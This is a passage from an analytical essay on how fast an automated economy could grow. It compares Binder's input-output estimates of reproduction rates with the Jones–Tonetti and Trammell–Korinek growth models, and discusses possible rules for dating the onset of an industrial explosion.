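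Factories without people would probably run longer hours. The US Census Bureau asks manufacturers how much they could produce in an emergency with crews working around the clock, allowing for maintenance. At that level of use, with priced labour, Binder's rate is 0.79. He expects an automated economy to operate between that level and running every hour of the week.

| Assumptions, added in turn | Present hours | Emergency hours | Every hour of the week |
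|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Robots and computing at central prices | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Costlier mining and fuel | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Delays in construction and delivery | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| Part of output goes to consumption | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

These figures assume that equipment wears out with age. Binder estimates that if all wear came from use instead, the emergency rate would be about 0.025 lower and the maximum about 0.09 lower.

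In the fastest-growing economy, machinery would rise from 1.1 per cent of output today to 17.1 per cent, construction from 4.7 to 19.5 per cent, and primary metals from 0.6 to 6.7 per cent. Robot making would be only 1.4 per cent and data centres 0.5 per cent. Prices would change along the way, so these shares are rough, but they explain why more expensive robots slow growth so little, because most of the work of reproduction goes into buildings, machines and metal.

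Binder also ran the free-labour calculation for 18 countries, using tables from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development that divide each economy into 45 industries. He set aside Ireland and the United Kingdom because of data problems (in Ireland, multinational companies book profits that their local factories did not earn). Results for the other 16 range from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France, with an average of 0.54. The American figure is also 0.54 in these tables, which Binder attributes to the coarser division of industries. The result is therefore not specific to American accounts. But the 16 countries share much of their technology, and the check leaves out China, for which Binder found no reliable data.

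The exact figures may not be reliable. Binder's May 2026 revision of the study recalibrated the robot and computing industries, which lowered the rates moderately. He also says that he wrote the appendices, which contain the method and most of the data, with heavy help from AI, and that they are less polished than the main text.

### Ore, fuel and building time

Fast growth would force mining companies to use poorer deposits, which take more equipment per tonne. Binder finds that for metals this would slow growth only slightly. Copper is the bulk metal most at risk, because the copper content of mined ore has already fallen from about 2 per cent in 1900 to 0.5 per cent. Even so, doubling the economy would raise the equipment needed to mine a tonne of copper by only about 40 per cent. For all metals together, he estimates that depletion lowers the growth rate by about 0.02.

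Oil is a more serious limit. Binder estimates that about 1,500 billion barrels remain recoverable with current technology, and that building an economy five times today's size would take 2,500 to 3,500 billion. In his summary table, he doubles the equipment needed in mining and fuel extraction to account for depletion and a switch to other energy sources. This lowers the emergency rate from 0.79 to 0.70.

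He then adds an average delay of one month for equipment and six months for buildings and other structures, which lowers the rate to 0.59, so the sector doubles in 1.2 years. A six-month average delay corresponds to about a year of construction, because builders commit materials gradually. Most factories take one to two years to build, though Tesla's Shanghai plant took 168 days.

The 0.59 is probably too high for an economy that gives up fossil fuels. Binder also models an all-electric economy directly, using costs projected for 2030. Before any delays, he gets 0.50 with nuclear power and 0.45 with solar panels and four hours of battery storage, both well below the 0.70 in his summary table. Delays of similar length would lower the solar figure to about 0.4, which means the economy would double in roughly 1.7 years. Even that is optimistic, because Binder has since agreed with a critic that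 four hours of storage is not enough. His later essay puts the doubling time of an electrified economy closer to two years than one.

### Payback times

Binder later used the matrix *M* to compare the limits that individual industries set. An industry's payback time is how long its equipment needs to produce enough output to replace itself, counting supplies used indirectly. In the three-industry example, adding capacity for one machine a year requires one more machine. The economy has to build 1.18 machines to deliver it, because others wear out in the process, so machine building has a payback time of 1.18 years. Adding capacity for one unit of materials a year requires 1.5 machines, which take 0.88 units of materials in all to build, so the materials industry has a payback time of 0.88 years.

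No economy can grow faster than 1 divided by the payback time of any of its industries. In the example, the limits are 0.85 a year from machine building and 1.13 from materials. The actual rate, 0.49, is well below both because each limit is calculated as if the other industry's output were free.

| Industry | Payback time with present energy sources | Payback time with solar electricity |
|---|---|---|
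| Oil and gas extraction | 41 days | 4 days |
| Electric power | 30 days | 19 months |
| Machine tools | 29 days | 29 days |
| Iron and steel | 18 days | 19 days |
| Computing | 10 days | 10 days |
| Growth rate of the whole economy | 1.15 a year | 0.48 a year |

With present energy sources, oil and gas extraction has the longest payback time, followed by electric power. With solar electricity, electric power has by far the longest. Machine tools, the bottleneck in Lowe's account of rapid expansion, come next in both cases. Energy can be called the bottleneck only in the solar economy, where electric power alone limits growth to 0.64 a year, close to the actual rate of 0.48. With present energy sources, the tightest limit, from oil and gas, is 9 a year, almost eight times the actual rate of 1.15, so no single industry explains that rate. Binder finds that free energy would raise it to only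 about 1.5.

The comparison also depends on how the table divides up industry. It lists machine tools, machine shops and lifting equipment as separate industries, each with a short payback time, but electric power as a single industry. Combining the machinery industries would lengthen their payback time even though actual production stayed the same.

The 1.15 is higher than the 0.79 from Binder's original study because he has removed the offices, drivers' cabs, payroll systems and other equipment and services that exist only because people work there. Labour costs and running hours are the same. Neither rate includes delays, and adding the shortest building times he considers feasible lowers 1.15 to 0.88. The solar rate of 0.48 is harder to reconcile with the original study, which gave a higher rate of 0.61 for an economy powered by 2023 solar technology without storage, even though it kept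 the offices. The solar estimates evidently depend a good deal on how Binder models solar power.

Better technology could greatly shorten the energy payback time. Binder sketches a solar panel that is little more than a plastic film, which robots would unroll on the ground and which would need to last only a year. Including overnight storage and a 1,000-kilometre power line, the system would generate the energy used to make it in about ten days. Once he includes the factories, their construction and the processing of materials, the energy supply could double in 16 days at best. That figure is a limit for one industry, not a forecast for the economy. The design relies on solar cells that nobody yet makes at scale, and on a battery catalyst that has lasted hundreds of hours in tests but would have to last a year.

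### Two rougher estimates

In an appendix to Forethought's note, Davidson and Hadshar estimate the initial doubling time of robots in two simpler ways and get about a year from both. They assume today's physical technology and plentiful AI to direct it.

One estimate in the note compares the value American manufacturing produced in 2022, given as "$2.6bn", with the physical capital it used, given as "$5.4bn". Both figures should be in trillions. The Economic Report of the President's *Gross domestic product (GDP) by industry, value added, in current dollars* (2025), which uses data from the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), gives $2,684.5 billion for manufacturing in 2022. FRED's *Current-Cost Net Stock of Fixed Assets* (2025), also based on BEA data, puts all private nonresidential fixed assets at $33.7 trillion at the end of that year, so $5.4 trillion is plausible for manufacturing, while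 $5.4 billion is implausibly small. The mistake does not affect the result, because the ratio of capital to yearly value is about two years either way.

The note also prints the formula upside down, as value divided by capital, although the working uses it correctly. More importantly, dividing capital by output gives the doubling time only if new factories produce nothing until the doubling is complete. With continuous compounding, a ratio of two years gives a doubling time of 1.4 years. Davidson and Hadshar then adjust for several factors. Quick construction would cost more and robot labour would not be free, but factories could run day and night, and AI management might cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four. Their final estimate is a doubling time of roughly a year or less.

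Their other estimate is of how soon a humanoid robot could pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times the hours at twice the average productivity would produce $240,000 of work a year. At a cost of $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. Binder's cheaper robot would take six weeks.

A buyer's payback period is much shorter than a reproduction time because the price of a robot covers only a small part of the cost of the factory that made it. Suppose a factory normally recovers its construction cost over ten years. If the number of robots doubles every year, the new factories have to be built almost at once, and Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the construction cost per robot is ten times as high. This increase and the added expense of rapid construction lengthen their estimate of the doubling time to one or two years. Savings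 on human mental labour bring it back to about one year, but Davidson and Hadshar trust this method less than their other one. Elsewhere in the same appendix, they conclude that real doubling times will probably be "on the order of a few years".

These results are close to Binder's, but the agreement is weak confirmation because the estimates are not fully independent. Davidson and Hadshar thank Binder and a colleague for suggesting the comparison of capital with output, and Binder cites their note among the estimates that agree with his. The input-output calculation is the better of the two approaches to capital because it includes the mines, power plants and construction firms that manufacturing depends on.

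### What the rate takes for granted

The reproduction rate leaves out new ideas, and there is theoretical support for doing so. Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production, so that machines can replicate themselves, would raise growth dramatically, while automating research alone might not. But the calculation takes the automation as given, so any reproduction rate can show that an industrial explosion is possible but indicates very little about how likely it is. Someone who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), made this point about Binder's analyses.

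Binder holds production methods fixed at those of 2017, which he considers conservative because firms designed them around expensive human workers. When he lets methods change, using only techniques that have existed somewhere, his central range for the growth rate is 1 to 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months. He is most confident about removing offices. The other changes include using cheaper machines that wear out sooner and older methods that need more labour and less equipment. Davidson and Hadshar expect growth to accelerate further as experience makes robots cheaper. They estimate from cost trends in other industries that the growth rate would double after the number of robots had doubled one to five times.

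Past automation lowered the reproduction rate. Binder calculates that the American rate has more than halved since 1947, because firms replaced workers with equipment and so needed more capital per unit of output. A plant designed to run without people might lower the rate further. Binder's model avoids this problem by assuming that robots take over workers' places at the existing machines, at a modest cost.

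That assumption requires robots to be fast as well as cheap. Binder's tenfold cost test covers bodies priced at $300,000, and he reports that humanoids currently cost in the low hundreds of thousands. Computing needs are less certain, because his central figure comes from an estimate of the human brain's processing power with a plausible range of four orders of magnitude. A tenfold test covers only part of that range. Neither test covers slow work. If a robot takes twice as long as a person to load a lathe, the lathe produces less, so each unit of output requires more equipment. In the three-industry example, robots that halved the output of every machine would lower *g* from 0.49 to 0.24, even if the robots cost nothing. The calculation also assumes that no essential task still needs a person.

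Binder argues that the dollar entries in the tables are detailed enough to track the underlying physical quantities, such as tonnes of steel and kilowatt-hours. Measuring steel in dollars or in tonnes gives the same *g*, provided that every buyer gets the same product at the same price. Errors arise when an industry sells different products to different customers. For example, a dollar spent on electronics might go toward cheap sensors in one factory and advanced processors in another, and these require very different equipment to make.

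Full reinvestment is unrealistic, because people will want to consume some of what the machines make. In Binder's essay, an economy that reinvests half its output doubles every 20 months. The last row of his table uses a standard formula for how much a society would choose to save, under which growth is

(*g* − *ρ*)/*η*.

Here *ρ* is the rate at which people discount the future, and *η* measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as they grow richer. Setting *ρ* to 0.1 and *η* to 1.5 reproduces Binder's figures to within rounding. He thinks competition would push reinvestment higher. If two equal countries could both grow at 0.8 a year, and one reinvested everything while the other reinvested half, the first would produce about twice as much as the second after two years.

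### Chips hidden inside a broad industry

A critic of Binder's study expected advanced chips to be the main obstacle to doubling physical capital every year, because chip plants are complex and their equipment has long lead times. Binder replied that his study concerns an economy already arranged for growth, not one starting from today's mix. There, he argued, chips need only a small part of total capital, even on pessimistic cost assumptions, and firms can make up for long lead times by starting more plants earlier. The critic still doubted that money could expand such a difficult industry so quickly, and suggested that the shortage might appear only around the fourth doubling. Another participant asked whether only the most advanced chips posed the problem, since older types would be easier to scale up.

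Binder admitted that he had not studied the question in detail and that a bottleneck could be hidden inside a larger industry. This could happen because he assigns each detailed industry the average equipment per dollar of output for its broader industry in the fixed-asset accounts. A chip plant therefore appears to need no more equipment per dollar than a plant that assembles electronic instruments.

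Correcting the average might change the result less than the critic fears. Suppose chip plants account for 5 per cent of the capital in the model but actually need three times as much equipment. Total capital then rises by 10 per cent, and a growth rate of 0.59 a year falls to 0.54. An extra two-year delay in building those plants would have about the same effect. Binder later gave each industry its own delay, with additional start-up time for chip plants, and got 0.68 a year, slightly more than the 0.63 from his simpler method. However, he assumed the fastest building times on record and no wait for permits.

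Neither correction can test whether chip making can expand in proportion to its inputs, as the equation assumes every industry can. If a handful of firms make the lithography machines and can't double their output in a year, even with unlimited funds and AI engineers, growth in everything that needs advanced chips will slow to their pace. Binder has since written that chips and robots, with their long supply chains, might plausibly constrain growth more than energy or raw materials. Separating chip plants and lithography makers from the rest of electronics in the tables would show how much equipment they need, but estimating how fast they can grow requires their record of expansion under heavy demand.

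## How far growth can go before every human task is automated

Some essential tasks will need people for a while, but by simple arithmetic, the output of capital goods could grow a great deal long before almost all of these tasks are automated. The proposal to date the onset from near-complete automation assumes that the remaining tasks hold growth back until then. Jones (2026) takes this view of the whole economy in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, where he expects growth to speed up only after machines have taken over the vast majority of the "weak links", the tasks that production cannot do without.

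In the three-industry economy, making a machine took 0.471 hours of human work, including work by suppliers, so 471 hours was enough to make 1,000 machines. After machine builders and materials producers had both automated 80 per cent of their work, a machine took 0.094 hours. The same 471 hours was then enough to make 5,000 machines, once there was five times as much equipment.

The output of capital goods cannot exceed the hours that people work divided by the hours embodied in each unit. Let *r*, the residual labour share, be the hours per unit of new capital goods relative to a base year. If the workforce and the remaining production methods stay the same, output can grow by a factor of 1/*r* before workers run short. This takes ln(1/*r*)/0.59 years at a growth rate of 0.59 a year, which is Binder's estimate for an automated American economy with long running hours and building delays.

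| Residual labour share, *r* | Output can grow | Years of growth at 0.59 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2-fold | 1.2 |
| 20% | 5-fold | 2.7 |
| 5% | 20-fold | 5.1 |
| 1% | 100-fold | 7.8 |
| 0% | without limit from labour | no limit |

Halving the residual share doubles the ceiling but allows only another 1.2 years of growth, because the economy doubles in that time. Cutting the share from 5 to 1 per cent, which means automating four-fifths of the remaining work, allows another 2.7 years.

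### Who can do the remaining work

The table depends above all on people being able to move to the tasks that machines cannot do. Suppose that wiring takes 5 per cent of the hours in new capital goods and is the only human work left. If every former machinist and clerk can wire a building, 20 times as many people are available to do it. If none of them can, there are only as many electricians as before, and output cannot grow at all. The residual labour share is 5 per cent in both cases. If a proportion *q* of the displaced workers can do the remaining job, the ceiling is

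1 + *q*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

If each unit of output still needs 5 per cent of the original human labour (*r* = 5 per cent), output can grow 10.5-fold if half of the displaced workers can do the remaining work, and 2.9-fold if a tenth can. Training also takes time. If an apprenticeship lasts four years and each electrician trains one person at a time, the number of electricians doubles every four years. The need for electricians to do the wiring would then limit growth to a continuous rate of 0.17 a year.

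Growth can go further if workers move in from other industries. If 20 of every 100 workers make capital goods and half of the other 80 join them, the limit is 3/*r* instead of 1/*r*. Binder thinks an early investment boom might well draw more people into factories. But as people grow richer, they may also want more nurses and teachers, which would keep some workers out of factories.

The ceiling is higher still if some of the remaining human work, such as design, does not grow with output. If 5 per cent of the work remains and half of that is design, output can grow 39-fold instead of 20-fold. Poorer ores lower the ceiling because each tonne of metal then takes more hours to mine.

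The times in the table are too short for an economy that starts with today's mix of industries. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder simulates the American economy after full automation and treats energy production as the best single measure of its size. With emergency running hours and no building delays, energy output doubles in 2.4 years and quadruples in 3.8. With a half-year building delay and half of all output reinvested, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second another 2.3. On that schedule, the economy would take more than six and a half years to reach a fivefold ceiling. Output of machinery and metals, however, doubles within months, because the United States now makes far less of them than rapid growth requires. Those industries would need more people for their remaining human tasks almost at once.

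### Growth after workers run short

Once everyone is busy, output can still grow if each unit takes less labour or if more people join the workforce. At the ceiling,

growth of output = growth of the workforce + rate at which embodied labour per unit falls.

With a constant workforce, output doubles in about 46 years if embodied labour falls by 1.5 per cent a year, which is close to Wirkierman's figure for American consumption goods and services. If embodied labour falls at a continuous rate of 30 per cent a year, output doubles in 2.3 years.

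An economy can therefore grow very fast while people still do a lot of the work. Suppose the residual labour share starts at 50 per cent and falls at 0.30 a year, while equipment could multiply at 0.59 a year. Output grows at 0.59 for 2.4 years before workers run short, by which time the share is 24 per cent. Growth then slows to 0.30 a year, still about ten times the usual pace of a rich country. By contrast, an economy whose share drops to 1 per cent and stays there can grow a hundredfold in about eight years, but after that only as fast as its workforce.

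How fast embodied labour falls therefore matters as well as its level. If it halves at least every 1.2 years, an economy growing at a rate of 0.59 never runs short of workers, even though embodied labour never reaches zero. But if it settles at any level above zero, the economy eventually reaches the ceiling.

### One task in twenty

Binder uses the 1/*r* argument to answer the objection that a few hard-to-automate tasks would prevent an industrial explosion. If people still have to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 can do it, and production can grow twentyfold before it needs more workers. He expects that someone will probably have worked out how to automate the last tasks by then.

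His arithmetic is right if the remaining task takes a twentieth of the hours, but if it takes a fifth, growth is capped at fivefold. His prediction about the last tasks has less support. Twentyfold growth takes about five years at a rate of 0.59 a year, and longer if it starts from today's mix of industries, so engineers would have that long to automate the work they had not yet been able to automate.

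Firms would have a strong incentive to automate the remaining tasks, because wages for that work would soar. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, show that as long as someone can build a machine for every task at some cost, rising wages eventually make those machines profitable. This makes a permanent ceiling on growth less likely. But it does not mean the machines will arrive within five years, and higher wages won't be enough if nobody knows how to build a machine or the law forbids it.

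### More output from people directed by AI

Embodied labour can fall a long way before robots replace anyone. In the first stage described in Forethought's note, AI directs human workers. Manual workers might carry phones with cameras and microphones so that an AI could watch them work and advise each person as they go. The AI could also redesign a factory's workflow and adjust many teams' plans at once.

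Davidson and Hadshar estimate that bringing workers closer to the standard of the best would double output, and that better-run organisations would triple it. Office workers moving to manual jobs after AI had taken over their mental work would double it again. Together, these gains would multiply output by twelve, which they round to about ten. After that, they expect human limits to constrain growth and robots to take over gradually, with people keeping the tasks at which they have the greatest advantage.

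The first two gains would cut the hours per unit to a sixth. The residual labour share would fall to 17 per cent and the self-reproducing fraction would reach 83 per cent, without any new robots. The third gain adds workers but does not change the hours per unit.

These estimates are rough. Davidson and Hadshar note that American labourers earn between $13 and $26 an hour, and that the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average. They put the top firms at about three times the average, which seems too large a gain to expect everywhere. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder cites American data in which a plant at the 90th percentile of its industry gets about 50 per cent more from the same inputs than the average plant. He attributes only about a third of the spread between plants to differences that AI could remove, such as poor management, and the rest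 to pricing, location and measurement error. On those figures, better organisation would add about 15 per cent, and the total gain would be nearer fivefold than tenfold. The comparison is loose because Binder's figures measure output per unit of all inputs, not output per worker.

More output also takes more machines, unless better-run plants get more out of each one. Without that improvement, tenfold output requires ten times as many machines, which would take about four years at a growth rate of 0.59 a year.

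### The same threshold in growth theory

Trammell and Korinek start with an economy in which machines can do everything that people do:

*Y* = *AK* + *BL*.

Here *Y* is output, *K* is the number of machines and *L* is the number of workers. *B* is a worker's yearly output, and *A* is the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. An extra machine adds *A* to output no matter how few workers there are, so an economy that keeps reinvesting grows exponentially without new ideas. If *A* also rises, growth accelerates, and the number of robots might double in one year and triple in the next.

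For partial automation, they divide production into many equal tasks. Machines can do a share *b* of them, and only people can do the rest. If one machine does one worker's job, people go on helping with the automatable tasks until

*K*/*b* = *L*/(1 − *b*).

Up to that point, an extra machine is worth as much as an extra worker, and the economy grows as if automation were complete. If machines can do 95 per cent of tasks, the point comes at 19 machines per worker. One worker and 19 machines do the work of 20 people, which is Binder's twentyfold growth. Trammell and Korinek also report a result by Korinek and Suh that if automation always stays ahead of the accumulation of machines, the economy never reaches that point and keeps growing as if no human tasks were left.

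Beyond the threshold, machines are plentiful and people do only the tasks that machines cannot. Each time the share of tasks done by people halves, twice as many people are available for each remaining task. The rule for growth at the ceiling then implies that output grows exponentially if machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year.

### Jones and Tonetti's weak links

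Jones and Tonetti also assume that production combines many tasks, but they conclude that faster growth could take decades to arrive. Leaving out some weights, output in their model is

*Y* = *Z*(∫*Yᵢ*^((σ−1)/σ) d*i*)^(σ/(σ−1)),

where *Yᵢ* is the amount of task *i* and *Z* covers other sources of productivity. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. At zero, the recipe is fixed. At any value below one, every task is essential, so even an infinite amount of all the others leaves output finite. Jones and Tonetti set σ to 0.3.

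Firms give each task to people or machines, whichever is cheaper. New ideas improve machines much faster than they improve people, so machines gradually take over more tasks. This raises output, part of which pays for research into still better machines. The last tasks to be automated are those least suited to machines.

Jones and Tonetti fit the model to American data since 1950, including ChatGPT's estimates of how many tasks machines do.

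| | 1950 | 1975 | 2000 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks done by machines | 33% | 55% | 72% | 81% |
| Share of income going to capital | 35% | 33% | 33% | 42% |

In the model, each year people get 0.5 per cent better at their tasks, the population grows by 1 per cent, a fifth of output goes into new capital and 5 per cent of capital wears out. Machines improve faster than people, by 3.6 percentage points a year in one version, as in American private business as a whole, and by 9.5 points in the other, as in the computer industry.

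| Pace of machine improvement | Growth rate | Income per person compared with the old trend |
|---|---|---|
| Private business | 2.5% a year by 2075 | 13% higher in 2060 |
| Computer industry | 6.1% a year in 2030, 9.6% in 2040 | 2.4 times as high in 2040 |

In the model's three cases for each speed, machines eventually do every task, never do 3 per cent of tasks, or leave people a share that shrinks towards zero without reaching it. At the private-business speed, the three paths are indistinguishable for 75 years. Much later, growth explodes in the first case and sinks towards 0.5 per cent a year in the second. At the computer industry's speed, income becomes infinite before 2060 in the first and third cases but not in the second, so growth can explode in this model before automation is complete.

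Whether it explodes in that third case depends on how strongly growth feeds back on itself. Jones and Tonetti measure the feedback as

Φ ≈ (*h* + *x*/(1 − σ))/*g*,

where *h* is the rate at which people improve, *x* is the fraction of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, and *g* is the initial growth rate of the economy. Private business has an *x* of 1.7 per cent, which makes Φ about 0.95. Growth then heads towards 19 per cent a year, though extremely slowly. The computer industry's *x* is about 4 per cent and its Φ about 2, well above the threshold of one at which growth explodes.

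The historical estimates also show that the level of automation is a poor guide to growth. By ChatGPT's figures, the share of tasks left to people fell from 67 per cent in 1950 to 19 per cent in 2023, but growth did not take off. The share fell by an average of only 1.7 per cent a year.

In the January 2026 version of their paper, Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.5 and forecast that output in 2060 would be 19 per cent above trend. By March they had lowered σ to 0.3 and their forecast to 13 per cent above trend.

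### Workers who move and inputs that substitute

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the gap between the two camps largely to weak links. Yet a low elasticity of substitution does not lower the 1/*r* ceiling, which already assumes the least favourable value, zero. In Trammell and Korinek's version with equal tasks and unlimited machines, output rises by a factor of

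(1/*r*)^(1/(1−σ)).

If people still do 5 per cent of tasks, output can grow at most 20-fold when σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is zero, 72-fold when σ is 0.3 and 400-fold when σ is 0.5.

Jones and Tonetti give a much smaller number for nearly the same event. They calculate that if machines did 95 per cent of tasks with infinite productivity, output would rise by a factor of 20^(σ/(1−σ)), which is only 3.6 when σ is 0.3. The estimate of 72 is 20 times larger only because all the displaced workers move to the remaining tasks in that calculation, whereas Jones and Tonetti's keeps the labour in those tasks unchanged. Workers do move in their long-run simulations, so immobile labour cannot explain the slow growth there.

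The gain from automating mental work depends heavily on whether the workers move to other tasks. Mental workers earn about a third of GDP, and Jones and Tonetti find that if machines did all of their work with infinite productivity, GDP would rise by less than a fifth. If those workers all moved to manual tasks and doubled the labour there, GDP would rise by 48 per cent under the same assumptions. Doubling the capital stock as well would bring the rise to 138 per cent. Davidson and Hadshar rely on this movement of workers for one of their two doublings.

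The elasticity matters more once workers have run short. Suppose human tasks then make up 5 per cent of costs and everything else becomes unlimited. Output could still rise 3.6-fold with σ at 0.3 and 20-fold with σ at 0.5, and there would be no limit with σ at one. Output could grow because firms would find ways to use less human work per unit of output. For example, a builder short of electricians might order wall panels with the cables already installed.

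Trammell and Korinek work through that last case for a factor in fixed supply, such as land or a rare skill. If the factor always earns 5 per cent of income, the long-run rate of economic growth is 20 times the rate of productivity growth. Productivity growth of 1 per cent a year would then support economic growth of 20 per cent a year.

In the January version of their paper, Jones and Tonetti cite estimates of 0.4 to 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital. Binder warns in *The AI Industrial Explosion* that such estimates come from small changes in wages. They are weak evidence about an economy where machine labour costs less than a tenth of a human wage.

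### How fast the last tasks go

The largest disagreement is over speed. If equipment grows at 0.59 a year, embodied labour must also fall at 0.59 a year for the supply of workers to keep up. That is about 35 times the rate at which machines have taken over the remaining tasks in American private business, and 14 times the rate in the computer industry. Cutting the human share from 5 to 1 per cent would take 95 years at the private-business rate and 38 years at the computer industry's rate of 4.2 per cent a year.

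Binder does not extrapolate from those rates, because the AI he assumes would open thousands of tasks to automation at about the same time. Even in the computer industry, whose record Jones and Tonetti treat as their extreme case, engineers had to automate tasks one by one. In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor forecasts growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040, arguing that automation will come earlier than Jones allows. The historical rates are good evidence about what happens if AI resembles earlier technology, but they provide little evidence about the effects of the general substitute for workers that Binder assumes.

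The last tasks may be slow to automate even with very capable AI, because firms first automate the tasks that are easiest for machines and leave the ones machines do worst. Trammell and Korinek add that new and often more complex tasks keep appearing, so a count of today's tasks understates how much is left. But people have a finite set of abilities, and machines that matched all of them could also do the new tasks.

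Jones and Tonetti assume that firms tend to automate labour-intensive tasks first. If that holds to the end, the last twentieth of tasks will take less than a twentieth of the working hours, so production could grow more than twentyfold before workers ran short.

### Slow GDP with fast-growing machinery

Jones and Tonetti list tasks that people may keep doing for decades: helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, running a kindergarten class, negotiating a delicate deal, playing professional sport and rewiring a renovated building. New factories require negotiation and electrical work, but the other three tasks contribute almost nothing to making factory equipment such as lathes. However, the model has a single product that serves as both consumption and capital, so in the model a shortage of kindergarten teachers also slows the production of lathes.

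In one of Trammell and Korinek's examples, machines reproduce without workers, but making consumer goods requires both machines and people. Consumption grows at α times the rate of capital, where α measures how much machines contribute to making consumer goods. If α is one-third and capital grows at 0.59 a year, consumption grows at about 0.20. If people and machines are harder to substitute for each other, consumption grows only as fast as technology makes workers more productive, while the stock of machines keeps doubling. Trammell and Korinek treat this example as a special case because they expect machines capable of driving rapid growth to replace labour generally.

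GDP adds up goods at their prices, so it can hide such a split. Suppose that capital goods make up a fifth of GDP, and that their output rises twentyfold while their price falls by 95 per cent and nothing else changes. GDP would then be 4.8 times as large measured at the old prices, but only 23 per cent larger at the new ones. Official methods that combine old and new prices would give something in between, although the number of new machines is the same in every case. For this reason, Binder forecasts physical output and does not try to convert it into GDP, so his forecast could be right even if GDP grows slowly.

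The forecasts also differ in how much output the economy reinvests. Jones and Tonetti assume it reinvests a fifth, and they start with capital worth 2.5 years of output. At those values, with 5 per cent annual depreciation, capital grows by 0.20/2.5 − 0.05, or 3 per cent a year, even if no task needs a person. Reinvesting all output would raise this to 35 per cent. In their model, full automation leads to explosive growth because machines keep improving, whereas in Binder's model it is enough to make more of the same machines.

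A society that mainly wanted human services would have little reason to reinvest so much, since more steelworks would not give it more nurses. But the competition Binder expects between countries would encourage heavy reinvestment, because military strength depends on how much a country builds, whatever happens to its GDP.

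## Choosing the event from which to date the onset

Machines could become able to do every job in capital goods production years before total output grows much faster. Output could also grow many times over while people still do part of the work. Dating the onset therefore requires choosing a single event. The table lists five candidates, with round numbers as thresholds.

| Rule | The onset is the date when |
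|---|---|
| Completion | the self-reproducing fraction of new capital goods reaches 95% |
| First system | some automated system, of any size, first expands without human labour |
| Doubling | output of energy or machinery doubles within five years |
| Flat hours | capital-goods output rises 30% in a year while hours worked in the core stay flat or fall |
| Halving | embodied labour in capital goods halves faster than the capital stock has been doubling |

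The proposed completion rule dates the onset from near-complete automation. The 30 per cent threshold comes from *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), which calls growth explosive when a year's world output exceeds 130 per cent of its highest earlier level. A rebound after a disaster therefore doesn't count.

The halving rule is a weaker form of the flat-hours rule. Hours worked in the core equal its output multiplied by the embodied labour per unit. If output grows at the same rate as the capital stock, hours fall whenever embodied labour halves faster than the stock doubles. But the halving rule doesn't require output to grow quickly, so it can give a much earlier date.

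### Binder's timeline

Binder's simulation of the transition provides a timeline for comparing the rules. From year zero, machines can do all human work, and an imaginary planner divides each industry's output between consumption and new capacity. People keep consuming what they consume today. The planner's final aim hardly affects the path because, over a long enough period, the quickest way to get much more of any product is to build up the fastest-growing mix of industries first and switch to that product at the end.

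The completion, first-system and halving rules all give year zero, because the simulation assumes full automation from the start. The doubling rule gives a different date for each product. Machinery output doubles within months, but energy output takes 2.4 years to double if plants run around the clock and 4.3 years if they keep their present hours. Energy output grows more slowly because the industry is already large and needs a lot of equipment to expand. The flat-hours rule follows machinery and gives a date in the first year, provided that people don't move into factory work in large numbers.

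Those dates for energy assume that new plants start operating at once and that all output beyond today's consumption goes into growth. With plausible building delays and saving rates, Binder gets about four to five years. If society invests only 30 per cent of its output and new capacity takes a year to start operating, the doubling takes 6.7 years. Investing more than about 70 per cent makes no difference, because the capital-goods industries can't physically expand any faster. Scrapping old buildings and equipment for their parts would save a few months at most, since people are still using most of them and much of the rest is housing.

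The simulation starts with mature automation, which shortens the simulated transition by leaving out the time that investors and builders would need to learn how to use it. It also starts from today's mix of industries, which lengthens the transition, because firms would probably have shifted towards capital goods before machines could do everything.

Counting robots would give another date. Forethought's note proposes measuring speed by the doubling time of the world's robots once they begin to replace people, and puts the most recent doubling at six years. In Binder's simulation, the number of robots needed for general work starts near zero and passes 20 million around year four. When there are very few robots, their number doubles quickly with little effect on total output, so a rule based on robots would need a minimum number of them as well as a doubling time.

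### A small automated sector in a large economy

Year zero is the date when machines become able to do the work, but somebody still has to build them. Binder's simpler model shows how long that could take. Investors put a fixed share of the existing economy's output into an automated sector, which reinvests everything it makes. Let *K* be the sector's capital, *g* its reproduction rate, *Y* the yearly output of the existing economy and *s* the share that goes into the sector. Capital then grows according to

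*dK*/*dt* = *gK* + *sY*.

If the sector starts from nothing and the old economy stays the same size, the solution is

*K* = (*sY*/*g*)(*e*^(*gt*) − 1).

Let *c* be the amount of capital the existing economy uses per unit of yearly output. Binder treats total output as having doubled when the automated sector has as much capital as the old economy, so that *K* = *cY*. This happens at

*t* = (1/*g*) ln(1 + *gc*/*s*).

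Americans invest about 13 per cent of GDP in physical capital, including housing. Binder takes this as a rough upper limit for *s*, since the automated sector has little use for the rest of what the economy makes. He finds that total output doubles in about five years if that share goes into the sector, and in about twelve if only 0.1 per cent does. Setting *g* to 0.6 and *c* to 3 gives similar times of 4.5 and 12.5 years. This value of *g* is close to the 0.59 a year in *The AI Industrial Explosion*. Investing 130 times less delays the doubling by only eight years, because the sector's own growth soon matters more than the initial investment.

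Measuring the automated sector by its capital is cautious because it gives later dates for the two doublings. Measured by net output, they would come at 3.6 and 11.5 years, because a sector that grows at 0.6 a year produces new equipment worth 60 per cent of its capital each year, while the old economy's annual output is worth only a third of its capital.

The same model gives a date for the completion rule. If all 13 per cent goes to the automated sector, people make new equipment worth *sY* each year and the sector makes *gK* by itself. The share that people make is therefore

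*sY*/(*sY* + *gK*) = *e*^(−*gt*),

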